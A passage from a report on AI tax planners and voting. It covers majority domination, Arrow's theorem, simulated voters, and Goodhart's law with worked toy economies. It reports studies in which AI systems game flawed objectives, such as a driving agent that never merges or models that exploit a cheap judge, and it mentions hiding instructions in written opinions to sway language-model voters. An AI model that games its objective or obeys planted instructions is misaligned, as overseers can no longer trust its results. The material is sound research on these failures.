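| 23.1% | Maximises the Nash product | 1.12 | 2.01 | 3.49 |
| 44% | Maximises the worst-off person's utility | 1.31 | 1.78 | 2.56 |

If the three people vote directly on tax rates, 12.5% beats any other rate. The poorest and middle person outvote the richest to reject any lower rate, and the middle and richest outvote the poorest to reject any higher one.

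Suppose they vote on objectives and each supports whichever leads to the best tax for them. Between the sum of utilities and the worst-off rule, the sum wins by two votes to one and the tax is zero. If someone adds the Nash product to the list, it beats each of the others by two votes to one and the tax is 23.1%, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Whoever writes the list of objectives therefore has a lot of power, and in Social Environment Design the list is fixed in advance.

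Voting on objectives still has the advantage that if wages change, the planner can look for a new tax under the same objective without another election. But voters have to predict what the planner will do with each objective, which is much harder than remembering which of two rules paid better.

### The apple-picking example

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues illustrate their framework with an apple-picking game much like the one in *Large Legislative Models*. In their version, the planner taxes apples in three brackets and returns the revenue in equal shares.

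The planner's objective is

η × (total apples) + (1 − η) × (apples of the worst-off agent)

where η is between 0 and 1. If η is 0.5, an extra apple for the worst-off agent counts twice as much as one for anybody else.

The agents don't cast votes. Each has a level of selfishness between 0 and 1, which determines how much it values its own apples relative to those of the agents around it. η is the group's average selfishness, and it is the same in every round because selfishness doesn't change during training. It's unclear why selfish agents should support total output, since a selfish agent with very few apples would do better under the worst-off rule.

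The example doesn't use the limit on policy changes either. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues released the code but reported no results, since they meant the example to illustrate a research agenda. The example is therefore not yet evidence that voting on objectives works.

### When the majority takes over

In one version of the LLM Economist, the language-model workers hold an election at the end of every tax year. Candidates each write a short platform, and the workers vote to keep or replace the current planner. Karten and colleagues describe two runs of this version.

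In the first, with three workers, two of them repeatedly voted each other into power. Their utilities stayed at around 8,000, while the third worker's was about 25% lower. Karten and colleagues call this a "tyranny of the masses". It may well be, but the gap alone doesn't prove it, because the workers also differ in skill, and the penalty for dissatisfaction with the tax system may have lowered the third worker's utility. Simulating the same three workers without elections would show how much of the gap was due to the majority's decisions.

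In the second run, 100 workers replaced their planner almost every year. Welfare jumped when a good tax schedule won the vote and drifted when a bad one did. Karten and colleagues write that this turnover can outperform the best fixed tax, but they describe good years rather than an average over the whole run.

The candidates could also promise things they couldn't deliver. One sample platform offers a research rebate and a payroll tax credit, although planners in this simulation can only change the rates in each tax bracket.

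Majority domination is a problem for any planner that maximises votes. Suppose a policy raises R by 1 for three players and lowers it by 3 for the fourth. Under Koster and colleagues' voting formula, the expected number of votes is about 2.42. Doubling the fourth player's loss to 6 lowers it only to about 2.41, so the planner has almost no incentive to limit a player's losses once it has lost their vote.

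Koster and colleagues reply that the problem is less serious in their game because the disadvantaged players outnumber the rich one, as they do in most countries. The rich player can also defend themselves by refusing to contribute, which is why the planner trained on rational players failed. But a minority with little to contribute could not protect itself this way.

They also suggest adding protections for minorities to the planner's objective, much as constitutions limit what majorities may do. A simple version would reject any policy that leaves someone below a minimum income. This could work well, but it brings back the problem that voting was supposed to solve, because somebody has to choose the minimum.

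Zhang, Zhao and colleagues hope that voting on objectives will help, since their framework doesn't require majority rule. Whether it helps depends on which voting rule is used instead. In the three-person economy, a majority could still pick whichever objective suited it.

### Dishonest votes

Suppose the three people each name a tax rate and the government uses the average. Their honest answers are 44%, 12.5% and 0%, which average 18.8%. If the poorest person says 100% instead of 44%, the average rises to 37.5%, much closer to the rate that person wants. The others then have a reason to exaggerate too.

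Using the middle answer solves the problem in this case, because the result is 12.5% whether the poorest person says 44% or 100%. This works only when the options form a line and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite, so it wouldn't work for seven separate bracket rates.

Koster and colleagues chose the rule for the bonus rounds by a lottery weighted by votes, so a rule that three of the four players voted for had a 75% chance of being used. With two options, voting for a rule always raises its chance, so players have no reason to vote for the rule they like less. But a rule with one supporter out of four is still used a quarter of the time, which is fine for a bonus round but harder to accept for a national tax.

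Zhang, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that participants may report their preferences untruthfully, and leave the problem to future work.

### Arrow's theorem

Even perfectly honest votes can be impossible to combine in a satisfactory way. Suppose three people vote on how to divide 300 coins:

| Division | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 100 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 200 | 100 |
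| C | 100 | 0 | 200 |

Two of the three people prefer B to A, two prefer C to B, and two prefer A to C. Whichever option the group chooses, a majority prefers another. A planner trained to beat the latest winner could cycle through the three options forever.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the difficulty isn't specific to majority voting. With three or more options, no method of turning individual rankings into a consistent group ranking can meet all of these conditions:

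- It works whatever rankings people have.
- If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B.
- The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person always gets their way.

In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved a related theorem about voting rules that pick one winner without chance. If at least three options can win, either one person dictates the result or somebody can sometimes gain by lying about their preferences. Koster and colleagues avoid this problem by offering only two options and using a lottery.

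One reply to Arrow is that real preferences may not produce circles. When the three people voted on a flat tax, one rate beat all the others. Koster and colleagues found no circles in their simulated tournament either, but it covered only a family of simple rules. Circles could still occur among the many rules that a neural network could produce.

Another way around Arrow's theorem is to ask people how strongly they feel. The theorem covers only methods that use rankings, whereas a power mean uses the size of each person's gain or loss. But researchers then have to compare one person's utility with another's, and voters have a new reason to exaggerate.

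Zhang, Zhao and colleagues build their framework on Arrow's description of voting but leave the choice of voting rule open. Designers can still choose one despite Arrow's theorem, but they have to decide which of the theorem's conditions to give up.

### What voters can foresee

Participants in Democratic AI didn't need much foresight, because they had played ten rounds under each rule before they voted. This is a strength of the method, but it works only for policies whose effects show up quickly. The harm from a tax that discourages people from training for a difficult career might take decades to appear.

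Even in a short game, early experience can be misleading. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues had some groups play three games in a row. Total earnings rose from the first game to the third under the researchers' planner but fell under the proportional rule, so someone who voted after one game would have underestimated the difference.

Longer trials would help when they're practical. Researchers could also show voters a forecast from the simulation, but then the vote would depend on the simulation's accuracy. Social Environment Design lets people vote again after seeing the results, giving them a chance to correct mistakes. However, its planner maximises the objective only for the current round, so neither the planner nor a short-sighted voter would have much reason to accept a loss now for a larger gain later.

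### Votes by simulated people

Simulated voters can vote on millions of policies, far more than a real electorate would have time to consider. Those in Democratic AI were fairly good at predicting which rule would win. They predicted that the planner's rule would win in all 15 combinations of starting coins and rival rules, and it won in 14, losing only in the setting with the greatest inequality. But they were poor at predicting the vote margins.

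Language models could stand in for voters on a wider range of questions. Gudiño-Rosero (*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, 2026) trained several models on Brazilian volunteers' choices between pairs of policies from the two main candidates' 2022 election programmes. The models predicted the volunteers' other choices better than a rule that assumes everyone always supports their own side's proposals. Adding the models' predictions to a sample of real answers also gave a more accurate estimate of the whole group's preferences than the sample alone.

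*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports less encouraging results. Its simulated people matched the individuals they represented only slightly better than simulated people given no personal details did. Their answers also varied less than real people's and were more rational. Too little variety is a serious flaw in a simulated electorate, because if most voters give the typical answer, a narrow majority can look like a landslide and a minority can disappear.

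Voters that read text can also be manipulated by it. Gudiño-Rosero tested attacks that hide instructions to the language model inside a written opinion, to push a group's summary towards one side. A candidate's platform in the LLM Economist would be an obvious place for such an attack.

Simulated votes are therefore most useful for narrowing down the options before real people vote, and for testing whether a voting rule produces voting cycles or lets a majority exploit everyone else. They can't show that real people accept a policy. Koster and colleagues present their method as a research tool and leave real policy decisions to elected representatives. Simulated votes also can't reveal preferences that the voters' formula leaves out. In Democratic AI, each simulated vote depends only on the voter's own payout, so the formula leaves out any wish to be fair to the other players.

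## How optimising a chosen objective goes wrong

Even if the simulation perfectly predicts the effects of every tax, the planner can still recommend a bad one, because its objective may leave out or distort something people care about. A rough objective is often good enough to rank three or four familiar taxes, but it is much less safe when a planner searches thousands of unfamiliar ones for the highest score.

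### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 remark about monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart said that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once a government uses it for control. Goodhart's law is better known in the wording "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin reformulated the law in 1996 and Marilyn Strathern popularised it in 1997.

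*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) lists four different failures that the law covers. The distinction matters because a remedy for one may not help with another.

The mildest form of the problem is selecting on error. Suppose a labour ministry pilots 100 job-training schemes and keeps the one that appears to raise earnings most. The true effects average £500 with a standard deviation of £300, and the pilots measure them with random errors that have the same standard deviation. If the winning pilot reports a gain of £1,500, the best estimate of its true effect is only £1,000, because a scheme that comes top of 100 is probably lucky as well as good. The ministry will be disappointed by the result, but it still picked the scheme with the highest expected benefit. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that this form is the easiest to deal with, since a statistician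 can correct for the expected luck.

The correction assumes that huge errors are rare. If a clerk occasionally adds a zero to a result, the highest-ranked results will mostly be clerical mistakes. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the frequency of very large errors determines whether optimising a measure too hard is merely useless or harmful. An error that is the same for every option does no damage, because it leaves the ranking unchanged.

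A planner can also push the economy into conditions where the measure no longer tracks the goal. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained software to drive a car merging onto a motorway in simulated traffic. The goal was short commutes, but the software maximised average speed. With ordinary drivers, a higher average speed means shorter commutes. The larger neural networks, however, learned to stop their car on the slip road and never merge, which can raise the average speed. Suppose 20 cars on the motorway travel at 60 miles an hour if the merging car waits, and all 21 travel at 50 if it joins. Waiting raises the average from 50 to about 57, but the waiting driver never completes the commute.

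Finally, people may game the measure. In the standard story, which Manheim and Garrabrant call "supposed", British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it. The high earners who bunched their income into alternate years to pay less tax did something similar.

In Manheim and Garrabrant's other category, the government's own action breaks the link between the measure and the goal. For example, a map of wind speeds shows where to put one windmill, but a hundred windmills there will slow the wind.

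### A planner that sets working hours

The working-hours example is this report's own illustration, as is the two-person economy it extends. In that economy the planner could only set a flat tax, and it chose a rate of 37.5% to maximise equality times productivity. This objective ignores effort, but that did little harm because the two people chose their own hours, and neither would work an extra hour unless the pay made up for the effort.

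Now suppose the planner also sets working hours. Both people must work L units, and the planner shares the output equally. One person produces 1 coin per unit of labour and the other produces 3, so total output is 4L and each receives 2L. Equality is perfect, so the score is 4L. Each person's utility is 2L − L²/2.

| Hours L | Equality times productivity | Each person's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.5 |
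| 2 | 8 | 2 |
| 3 | 12 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 0 |
| 6 | 24 | −6 |

The score rises without limit as L increases, but both people's utility peaks at L = 2. At L = 4 they are no better off than if they did no work and consumed nothing, and above that they are worse off.

Giving the planner control over hours does great damage when the objective ignores effort, but it helps when the objective counts effort. A planner maximising the utility of the worst-off person would set L = 2 and give each person a utility of 2, whereas the best flat tax gives the poorer person only 1.39. An objective that worked well in a study of tax rates therefore needs testing again if someone adds, say, a work requirement for benefits to the planner's options.

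Pan and colleagues found the same pattern in several simulators. They wrote nine flawed objectives for traffic control, a pandemic, insulin dosing and an Atari game, then varied how capable the trained software was, mainly by changing the size of its neural network. In five of the nine cases, the score on the intended objective fell as capability rose, and in four of those it fell suddenly at some threshold. Giving the software finer control over a car's acceleration left its score on the flawed objective about the same but lowered its score on the intended one.

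Giving the right quantities the wrong weights did harm in one case out of four. Replacing or omitting a quantity did harm in three out of four, and the one objective that covered too small a stretch of road also did harm. Nine cases are too few for a general rule, but they suggest that a designer should worry more about what the formula leaves out than about whether equality deserves a weight of 0.4 or 0.5.

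### Leaving something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general result about objectives that leave out some of what people value. They model the world as a list of attributes that people value, such as income, free time and clean air. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited. A machine receives an objective that includes only some of the attributes, and it keeps changing the world to raise that objective as far as it can.

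If the machine settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from its objective ends up at its lowest possible level. If free time were omitted and still above its minimum, for example, the machine could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to raise income, and get a higher score.

How bad this is depends on what the minimum is. The main theorem is that people's utility eventually falls below any level one cares to name, whichever attributes the objective includes, if two conditions hold:

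- For any level of utility, the possible worlds that reach it form a bounded set (strictly, a compact one). Roughly, moving far enough in any direction leads to a world that is either impossible or unacceptable.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

Diminishing returns are one way to meet the first condition. This means that the benefit of putting another unit of resources into any attribute shrinks towards zero as that attribute grows. Utility and costs must also meet some technical requirements on their shape.

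In the working-hours example, the omitted attribute is free time. With no limit on hours, utility falls indefinitely. If the law caps L at 3, the planner sets L = 3 and each person has a utility of 1.5, which is still more than the poorer person can get from any flat tax. The objective still omits free time, but the cap limits how much of it people can lose.

The theorem describes where optimisation ends up but doesn't show how soon the damage starts. A government that moves a few tax rates by five points may stop long before the turning point, and in many real economies health and income can still improve together. The NeurIPS meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) also raised the question of how well the results apply to current real-world settings. The theorem seems most useful as a reason to list what an objective omits and to ask how low each item could go.

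The effect appears in a pandemic simulator after a finite amount of optimisation. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) trained a simulated policymaker to choose how strict a lockdown should be, using an objective that left out the political cost of its decisions. On the full objective, where higher is better, a sensible starting policy scored −12.3, the policy trained on the incomplete objective scored −29.6, and one trained on the full objective scored −2.7.

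People could disagree about what went wrong, though. In Pan and colleagues' version of the same simulator, larger networks tightened restrictions early, before many people were ill, and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. Many epidemiologists would call that a success. It counts as a failure only because the full objective includes the unrest that early restrictions might provoke, so even the "true" score depends on someone's judgement about what to include.

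### Evidence from learned reward models

Most of the recent evidence on optimising a learned objective comes from language models. Developers often can't write a formula for a good answer, so they train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, or use another language model to grade answers against a list of criteria. They then train the main model to score highly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) is the standard early study of what happens when that training goes too far.

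In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions, using a cheap language model to judge its answers. Every 20 training steps, both this judge and a stronger one graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. Both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% at about step 240, then fell to an average of 28.2% late in training, while the cheap judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell much more steeply, from 67.5% to about 46%. The stronger judge also makes mistakes, but a constant bias in either judge couldn't make one score fall while the other rose.

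In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal model's accuracy fell from 50% to 33% between training steps 15 and 45 as its reward improved, though the test had only 84 questions. By the end of training, its answers were longer, contained more citations, and sounded more like a lawyer's. In *MEND* (2026), training an image generator on a learned measure of beauty raised that measure from 5.2 to 9.7, while the scores from every other evaluator fell sharply.

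A rise followed by a fall isn't guaranteed. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) found this pattern in 19.3% of a large set of small artificial problems with imperfect objectives. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) summarises earlier work that includes cases of steady improvement and of immediate decline. The outcome depends on whether optimisation favours the behaviour that the measure gets wrong.

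### What carries over to a learned welfare function

A welfare function learned from surveys or past decisions has the same basic weakness as a reward model. Researchers fit it to a limited set of choices, but the planner then uses it to score outcomes that nobody was asked about. Pardeshi and colleagues' guarantee covers new choices of the same kind as those in the data, but a planner that searches for extreme scores will also consider other kinds.

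As with a chatbot, a rising score doesn't guarantee that a planner is choosing better policies, and researchers have no better measure to check a welfare function against. The closest substitute is probably a second survey that measures the same values in a different way, which researchers keep out of training and use only to score the result.

A power mean can go wrong in fewer ways than a neural network. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. A power mean with positive weights can't learn a pattern like this, because it has few adjustable numbers and always rises when everyone's utility rises. It can only be wrong about how to trade one person's gain against another's.

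In the two-person economy, these errors cause fairly small losses. Suppose a planner learns p = 0.5, roughly what Layard and Oparina's survey implies, but the right value is −1, which is in the range implied by the British study of gambles. The planner sets a tax of 19% instead of 34.9%. Measured by the power mean with p = −1, the result is about 9% worse than the best available, and no tax would be 52% worse.

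This protection covers the formula that combines utilities but not the utilities themselves. If the planner that sets working hours measures well-being by consumption alone, both people have 2L, and the power mean is also 2L for every value of p. The score then rises without limit as L increases, however carefully researchers estimated p. If the planner measures well-being correctly, every power mean that can be calculated peaks at L = 2. A project that spends its whole budget on estimating p, then uses after-tax income as utility because the data are handy, would have done better to spend the money on measuring well-being.

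The numbers from language models don't carry over to tax planners either, so we can't predict that a planner will start doing harm after 240 steps. A planner that sets seven tax rates also has far fewer ways to exploit an error in its objective than a model that can write any sentence. That would change if researchers replaced the power mean with a large neural network trained on people's judgements. Such a network might capture values that the power mean misses, but it could also learn an error like the one that led to the apologies.

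### Showing the frontier and setting floors

In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2020) considers some distortion from metrics unavoidable, so the realistic aim is to limit it. The simplest remedy is to avoid choosing a single objective. Researchers can train the planner for many settings and publish the whole frontier, the set of outcomes that can't improve in one respect without getting worse in another. In Zhang and colleagues' apple-picking game, they could do this by varying η. Officials can then choose between outcomes, which is easier than choosing between values of p.

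Plotting the frontier takes computing time because each combination of parameter values needs its own trained planner. Ten values of one parameter need ten planners, and ten values for each of three independent parameters need a thousand. The frontier also shows only the quantities the researchers chose to plot. For the planner that sets hours, a chart of output against equality would show output rising while equality stayed perfect, as if there were no trade-off.

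A government could instead fix certain rights and minimum incomes as constraints that the planner must meet whatever the score. This suits people who think that some claims shouldn't be traded off against other goals. But the planner will often go right up to the limit. If nobody may end up worse off than by refusing to work, the planner that maximises 4L sets L = 4, where both people have a utility of exactly zero. If the minimum utility is 1.5, it sets L = 3, and both people again get only the minimum.

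Choosing the floor is also an implicit welfare judgement. In the flat-tax version, a planner that maximises total output but must give the poorer person a utility of at least 1.25 chooses a tax of 26.9%, the same rate it would choose by maximising the Nash product. No flat tax could meet a floor of 1.5. Laidlaw and colleagues point out more generally that constraints shift the difficulty from designing the objective to specifying the constraints.

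### Hedging between objectives

If several objectives seem plausible, the planner can maximise the lowest of their scores, to avoid a policy that scores very badly on any of them. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this among other ways of combining reward models.

In the two-person economy, the sum of utilities is highest with no tax, and the poorer person's utility is highest at a tax of 44.4%. If each is measured as a share of its own maximum, the lower share is largest at a tax of 28.6%, where both are at 92%. That looks like a good compromise for someone who can't decide between the two objectives.

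However, the result depends on the rescaling. With the raw scores, the poorer person's utility is always lower than the sum, so the planner ignores the sum and chooses 44.4%. The result also depends on which objectives are listed. A planner that hedged between total output and equality times productivity would still raise working hours without limit, because both objectives leave out effort. A planner that guards against every conceivable objective may do nothing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the machine might do unlimited damage to an omitted attribute in return for a tiny gain, the choice with the best worst case is to switch it off at once.

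Yang and colleagues leave out a random 30% to 50% of the grading criteria at each training step, so the model can't rely on exploiting any one of them. On the science questions, the largest model finished at about 53%, compared with 46% without this change, but it had still fallen 16 to 18 points from its peak. A tax planner could similarly train with a new random value of p each round, but the result might be a compromise that nobody favours.

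### Smaller steps and earlier stops

Limiting how far a policy may depart from the current one keeps the planner near outcomes where the objective is known to work. Laidlaw and colleagues turn this into a formula. The planner maximises

J − λ·√χ²

where J is its usual score and χ² measures how unusual the resulting situations are compared with those under the existing policy. They set λ = σ·√(1 − r²), where σ is the spread of scores under the existing policy and r is the correlation there between the objective and what people really want. If r is 0.9, λ is 0.44σ. If r is 0.5, it is 0.87σ, so a worse objective calls for a tighter leash.

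In the pandemic simulator, the best policy trained with this formula scored −10.7. It improved on the starting policy's −12.3 and avoided the disastrous −29.6, but achieved only about a sixth of the gain possible with the full objective. The results also depended on what the researchers limited. Keeping each decision close to the old ones brought no improvement. In the insulin simulator, repeatedly giving slightly smaller doses left patients with dangerous glucose levels. Limiting tax-rate changes to a few percentage points per year may likewise protect people less than limiting how far anyone's income can fall.

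The deeper problem is that the existing policy becomes the standard for what counts as safe. If that policy treats some group badly, small steps will take a long time to correct this.

Stopping the search early is a cruder way to limit change. Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule that needs an upper bound on how far the written objective might differ from the true one. The planner stops when a further change in behaviour raises the score too little to guarantee an improvement under every objective within that bound. In their experiments the rule prevented every decline, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the achievable reward on average, depending on the type of problem. That is a large loss, given that most of their runs would not have declined without the rule.

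The bound must also be right. Each extra hour adds the same amount to the score 4L, so the score alone gives no reason to stop at 2. Deciding when to stop therefore requires outside information, such as Yang and colleagues' stronger judge. They used that judge only for periodic checks because it cost 20 times as much as the cheap one.

### Revising the objective

People can also change the objective after seeing its effects. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares this with business contracts in which both sides leave gaps on purpose because they expect to renegotiate when they know more.

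Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show when revising the objective works. In each round, people include the attributes that currently matter most to them per unit of resources. The machine then makes a small change, and people see the result before choosing again. In the working-hours example, at L = 1 another unit of work brings each person 2 coins and takes effort worth about 1, so output is a reasonable target. At L = 2 the gain and the effort are worth the same, so free time should be added to the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that every round improves people's lives if the steps are small enough and the machine never wastes resources. If the machine can also hold the omitted attributes fixed during each round, repeated revision leads to the best possible outcome.

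Those conditions are hard to meet. People have to notice the harm before the next step, which is difficult when it builds up slowly. They also need the power to change course, but a government that can change its objective after seeing the results can also choose one that makes those results look good.

Evidence from language models is moderately encouraging. Wolf and colleagues collected preferences, fitted a reward model and trained the language model on it, repeating this cycle four times with a larger model in place of human judges. Over-optimisation generally shrank with each round, especially when they kept the data from all earlier rounds. But for most methods the gains diminished after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

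### Are existing targets any better?

A defender of simulated planners can fairly reply that governments already pursue crude targets. Suppose a government has 1 million to spend on reducing the number of people with incomes below 10,000. It can lift 10,000 people to that line by giving 100 each to those on 9,900, or lift 200 people by giving 5,000 each to those on 5,000. The first plan does better on the target but does nothing for the poorest. Zhang and colleagues add that policymakers' incentives often differ from the public's, and that officials may put special interests or re-election first.

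A written objective has advantages over a decision made in a cabinet meeting. Anyone can test whether it ignores effort or gives the richest person no weight, and opponents can propose a different one. Zheng and colleagues stress that their planner accepts any objective the designer chooses, so a critic could rerun the study with another, whereas nobody can rerun the meeting.

The reply overlooks that the planner optimises its objective harder than a finance minister does. A minister who cares only about growth still has to deal with courts, colleagues, protests and an election, and will usually give up on a policy that makes everyone miserable. Nothing comparable restrains the planner that maximises 4L. Pan and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since less capable software often did less harm with the same flawed objective.

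A government could publish its objective and use it to score proposals drafted by people, rather than giving it to a planner to optimise. This would keep most of the openness of a published objective with much less searching for loopholes, although political parties would presumably soon learn to write proposals that score well.

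## Checking a simulated policy before anyone uses it

A planner with a sound objective and successful training can still give bad advice because the simulated economy differs from the real one. The simulation-to-reality gap is the difference between a policy's effect in the simulation and its effect on real people, and one wrong number in the simulation can make it very large.

### One wrong elasticity

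In the two-person economy, the incomes without tax are 1 and 9 coins. Suppose the government wants to maximise the poorer person's consumption, and its simulator assumes an elasticity of 0.25. The planner recommends a flat tax of 75%, which is the best rate for that elasticity, and predicts that the poorer person will consume 2.83 coins.

If the true elasticity is 1, the poorer person consumes 1.00 coins, the same as with no tax, though they work only a quarter as much. Total output falls from 10 coins to 2.5, and the richer person's consumption falls from 9 coins to 1.5. A tax of 37.5% would have raised the poorer person's consumption to 1.56 coins.

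The opposite mistake does less harm. If the simulator assumes an elasticity of 1 and the truth is 0.25, the government sets a tax of 37.5% and the poorer person consumes 2.22 coins. That is less than the 2.83 they could have had but more than the 1.56 that the simulator predicted, so the government would probably count the policy as a success and never find out that a better one was possible.

The checks on training described earlier wouldn't catch the 75% error, because the simulated people are already doing the best they can and restarting the search would lead to the same rate. Matching the income distribution wouldn't catch it either. An elasticity of 1 comes from an effort cost that rises with the square of labour, and an elasticity of 0.25 from one that rises with the fifth power. To reproduce incomes of 1 and 9, the designer gives the richer person a wage of 3 in the first case and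 about 5.8 in the second. Both simulators then fit the observed incomes exactly, yet the recommended tax from one is twice that from the other. This matters in practice because the AI Economist and the LLM Economist were both matched to real people mainly by their income distributions.

### Does relearning answer the Lucas critique?

The first advantage Zheng and colleagues list for the AI Economist is that it avoids the Lucas critique, because its agents adapt along with the policy. This claim has some merit. Economists responded to Lucas by deriving behaviour from things they hoped a policy wouldn't change, such as preferences and technology, and the AI Economist does the same with trained networks instead of equations.

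But the people in both simulators in the example above also respond perfectly to every tax, and the recommendations differ only because the designer gave the people in each simulator a different attitude to work. Relearning helps keep simulated behaviour from becoming outdated when the policy changes, but it can't correct preferences that the designer set wrongly.

A simulation also can't produce a response that the designer left out. An agent in Gather-Trade-Build can learn to game the tax system but not to evade tax, however long it trains, because none of its 50 actions hides income.

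Preferences may also change with policy. If a tax reform draws many more mothers into paid work, for example, the next generation may have different views about who should work. An agent with a fixed utility function can't represent that change.

### What the simulations leave out

Migration is probably the easiest omission to illustrate. Suppose the elasticity is 1 and the richer person could have a utility of 3 by moving abroad. At a tax of 35%, they stay, with a utility of 3.04, and the poorer person consumes 1.56 coins. At 37.5%, the richer person's utility would be 2.93, so they leave. The poorer person then receives none of the richer person's tax and consumes only 0.63 coins. A planner trained without migration would choose 37.5%, which is just high enough to make the richer person leave. A real country would lose some of its high earners, not all of them, but the best rate would still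 be lower than the one chosen in a simulation without migration.

Gather-Trade-Build has no firms, and the single firm in later simulators can't represent competition between employers or a company that moves its profits to another country.

The simulations also mostly leave out politics. The AI Economist's planner set its highest tax rates on middle incomes, but every Dutch party in the study of election programmes gave middle-income people the highest welfare weights, so voters might reject a schedule like the planner's.

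Simulations also assume that the government keeps its promises, but a real government can change its policy after people have responded to it. Suppose it promises not to tax savings, and a household saves 100 coins. The government can then raise 50 coins by taxing half of those savings, and the tax can't discourage saving that has already happened. Households that expect this will save less, so a simulation that assumes the promise is binding will overestimate how much people save.

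Evasion and migration would make high earners more responsive to taxes than they are in the simulations, so leaving them out pushes the recommended rates up. However, the agents in Gather-Trade-Build already respond far more strongly than real taxpayers seem to, which pushes the rates down. Nobody knows which error is larger, so adding a safety margin in one direction won't fix the problem.

### Replaying a known reform

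Researchers should first check whether the simulation can reproduce the effects of a tax reform that has already happened. They would fit it to data from before the reform, enter the new rates, and compare the predicted change in incomes with the real one. The American tax rise of 1993 would be a demanding test, because a good simulation should show executives taking income early, in 1992, and much smaller lasting changes.

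None of the main studies of simulated tax planners reports a test like this. *GPS-Bench* (2026) covers policy simulations more broadly and reports that they are rarely scored against what actually happened. To test them on past policies, it reconstructs the information that was public before each decision and keeps later records out of the prediction. A tax study would need to do the same, because a language model's training data may include how a famous reform turned out.

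Predicting changes in the economy is more important than predicting its level. Mi and colleagues compared their 2026 simulation of the US economy with a 1999 life-cycle model for the years 2020 to 2024. The simulation's typical error for the level of output was about 2.5%, compared with 3.7% for the older model. But it was no better at predicting annual output growth, with an error of 2.71 percentage points compared with 2.66 for the older model.

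Households' responses to a fall in income are especially relevant because a tax rise also reduces take-home income. When household incomes fell, Mi and colleagues' network predicted a median drop in consumption of roughly 7.5%, but the actual drop was about 3%. A planner using these simulated households might therefore overestimate how much a tax rise would reduce spending.

### The pandemic study

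*Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2021) was an early attempt by the AI Economist team to fit a simulated economy with a planner to real data. It simulated the American response to COVID-19. The agents were the governments of the 50 states and Washington, D.C., which chose how strict to make their restrictions. The planner was the federal government, which could pay each person up to $55 a day. Each government maximised a weighted average of a health index, based on deaths, and an economic index, based on output.

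The researchers fitted the simulation to data from 2020 and tested it on data from early 2021. Given the real policies, it explained 54% of the variation in unemployment and 35% of the variation in deaths in the test period. That is respectable for a simple model of a pandemic, but most of the variation in deaths remains unexplained.

Trott and colleagues ran the trained policies and the real policies through the same simulation, which is fairer than comparing a simulated outcome with a real one. The trained policies were stricter at the start and relaxed sooner. They led to fewer deaths but higher average unemployment. Federal welfare was 4.7% higher than under the real policies, and welfare was higher in 33 of the 51 states.

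The trained planner paid out $35 billion on average, while the real payments came to $630 billion. The simulation counted payments only through their effect on a state's total output and behaviour, and through the cost of federal borrowing. It had no individual households, so it couldn't count benefits such as keeping someone from losing their home. The gap therefore doesn't show that most of the real payments were wasted.

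The Lucas critique applies to this study. The state governments learned, but fixed equations represented the public, so the same restrictions always had the same effect on transmission. Trott and colleagues acknowledge that people might comply less after months of restrictions. They also trained their policies for March 2020 in a simulator fitted to data from the rest of that year, which no government had at the time. They describe the study as a proof of concept and don't endorse using its policies.

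They suggested fitting future simulations at two levels, using data on individuals to imitate behaviour and national data to match the totals. Mi and colleagues did both in 2026 and held back several years of data for testing. Fitting methods have improved a lot since 2021, but testing how people respond to a new policy has improved much less, because no dataset contains responses to untried policies.

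### Varying the assumptions

After a successful replay, researchers should change the behavioural assumptions and check whether the recommendation still holds. Trott and colleagues varied how strongly unemployment and transmission responded to restrictions. The trained policies still beat the real ones in most combinations, but not when the researchers changed both responses a lot.

This kind of test can also help to choose the policy. Suppose a government doesn't know whether the elasticity in the two-person economy is 0.25 or 1:

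| Tax rate | Poorer person's consumption if the elasticity is 0.25 | If it is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5% | 2.22 | 1.56 |
| 55% | 2.62 | 1.44 |
| 75% | 2.83 | 1.00 |

A tax of 55% achieves about 92% of the best possible result in both cases. That makes it a sensible choice for a government that can't narrow the range of elasticities, though it would be a poor choice if other evidence strongly favoured one of them.

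Varying the numbers doesn't test the structure of the simulation, however. The simulation in the pandemic study didn't let infections cross state lines, and none of the sensitivity tests changed that. To test the structure, researchers need to add at least some of the missing behaviour, such as migration, and run the search again.

### Agents the planner has never met

A planner might also do well only because it has adapted to the agents it trained with. Researchers can test for this by freezing its policy and running it with different agents. For example, they could apply a tax schedule trained on reward-learning agents to simulated households fitted to survey data, or apply the schedule from one of the AI Economist's divided maps to the agents on another.

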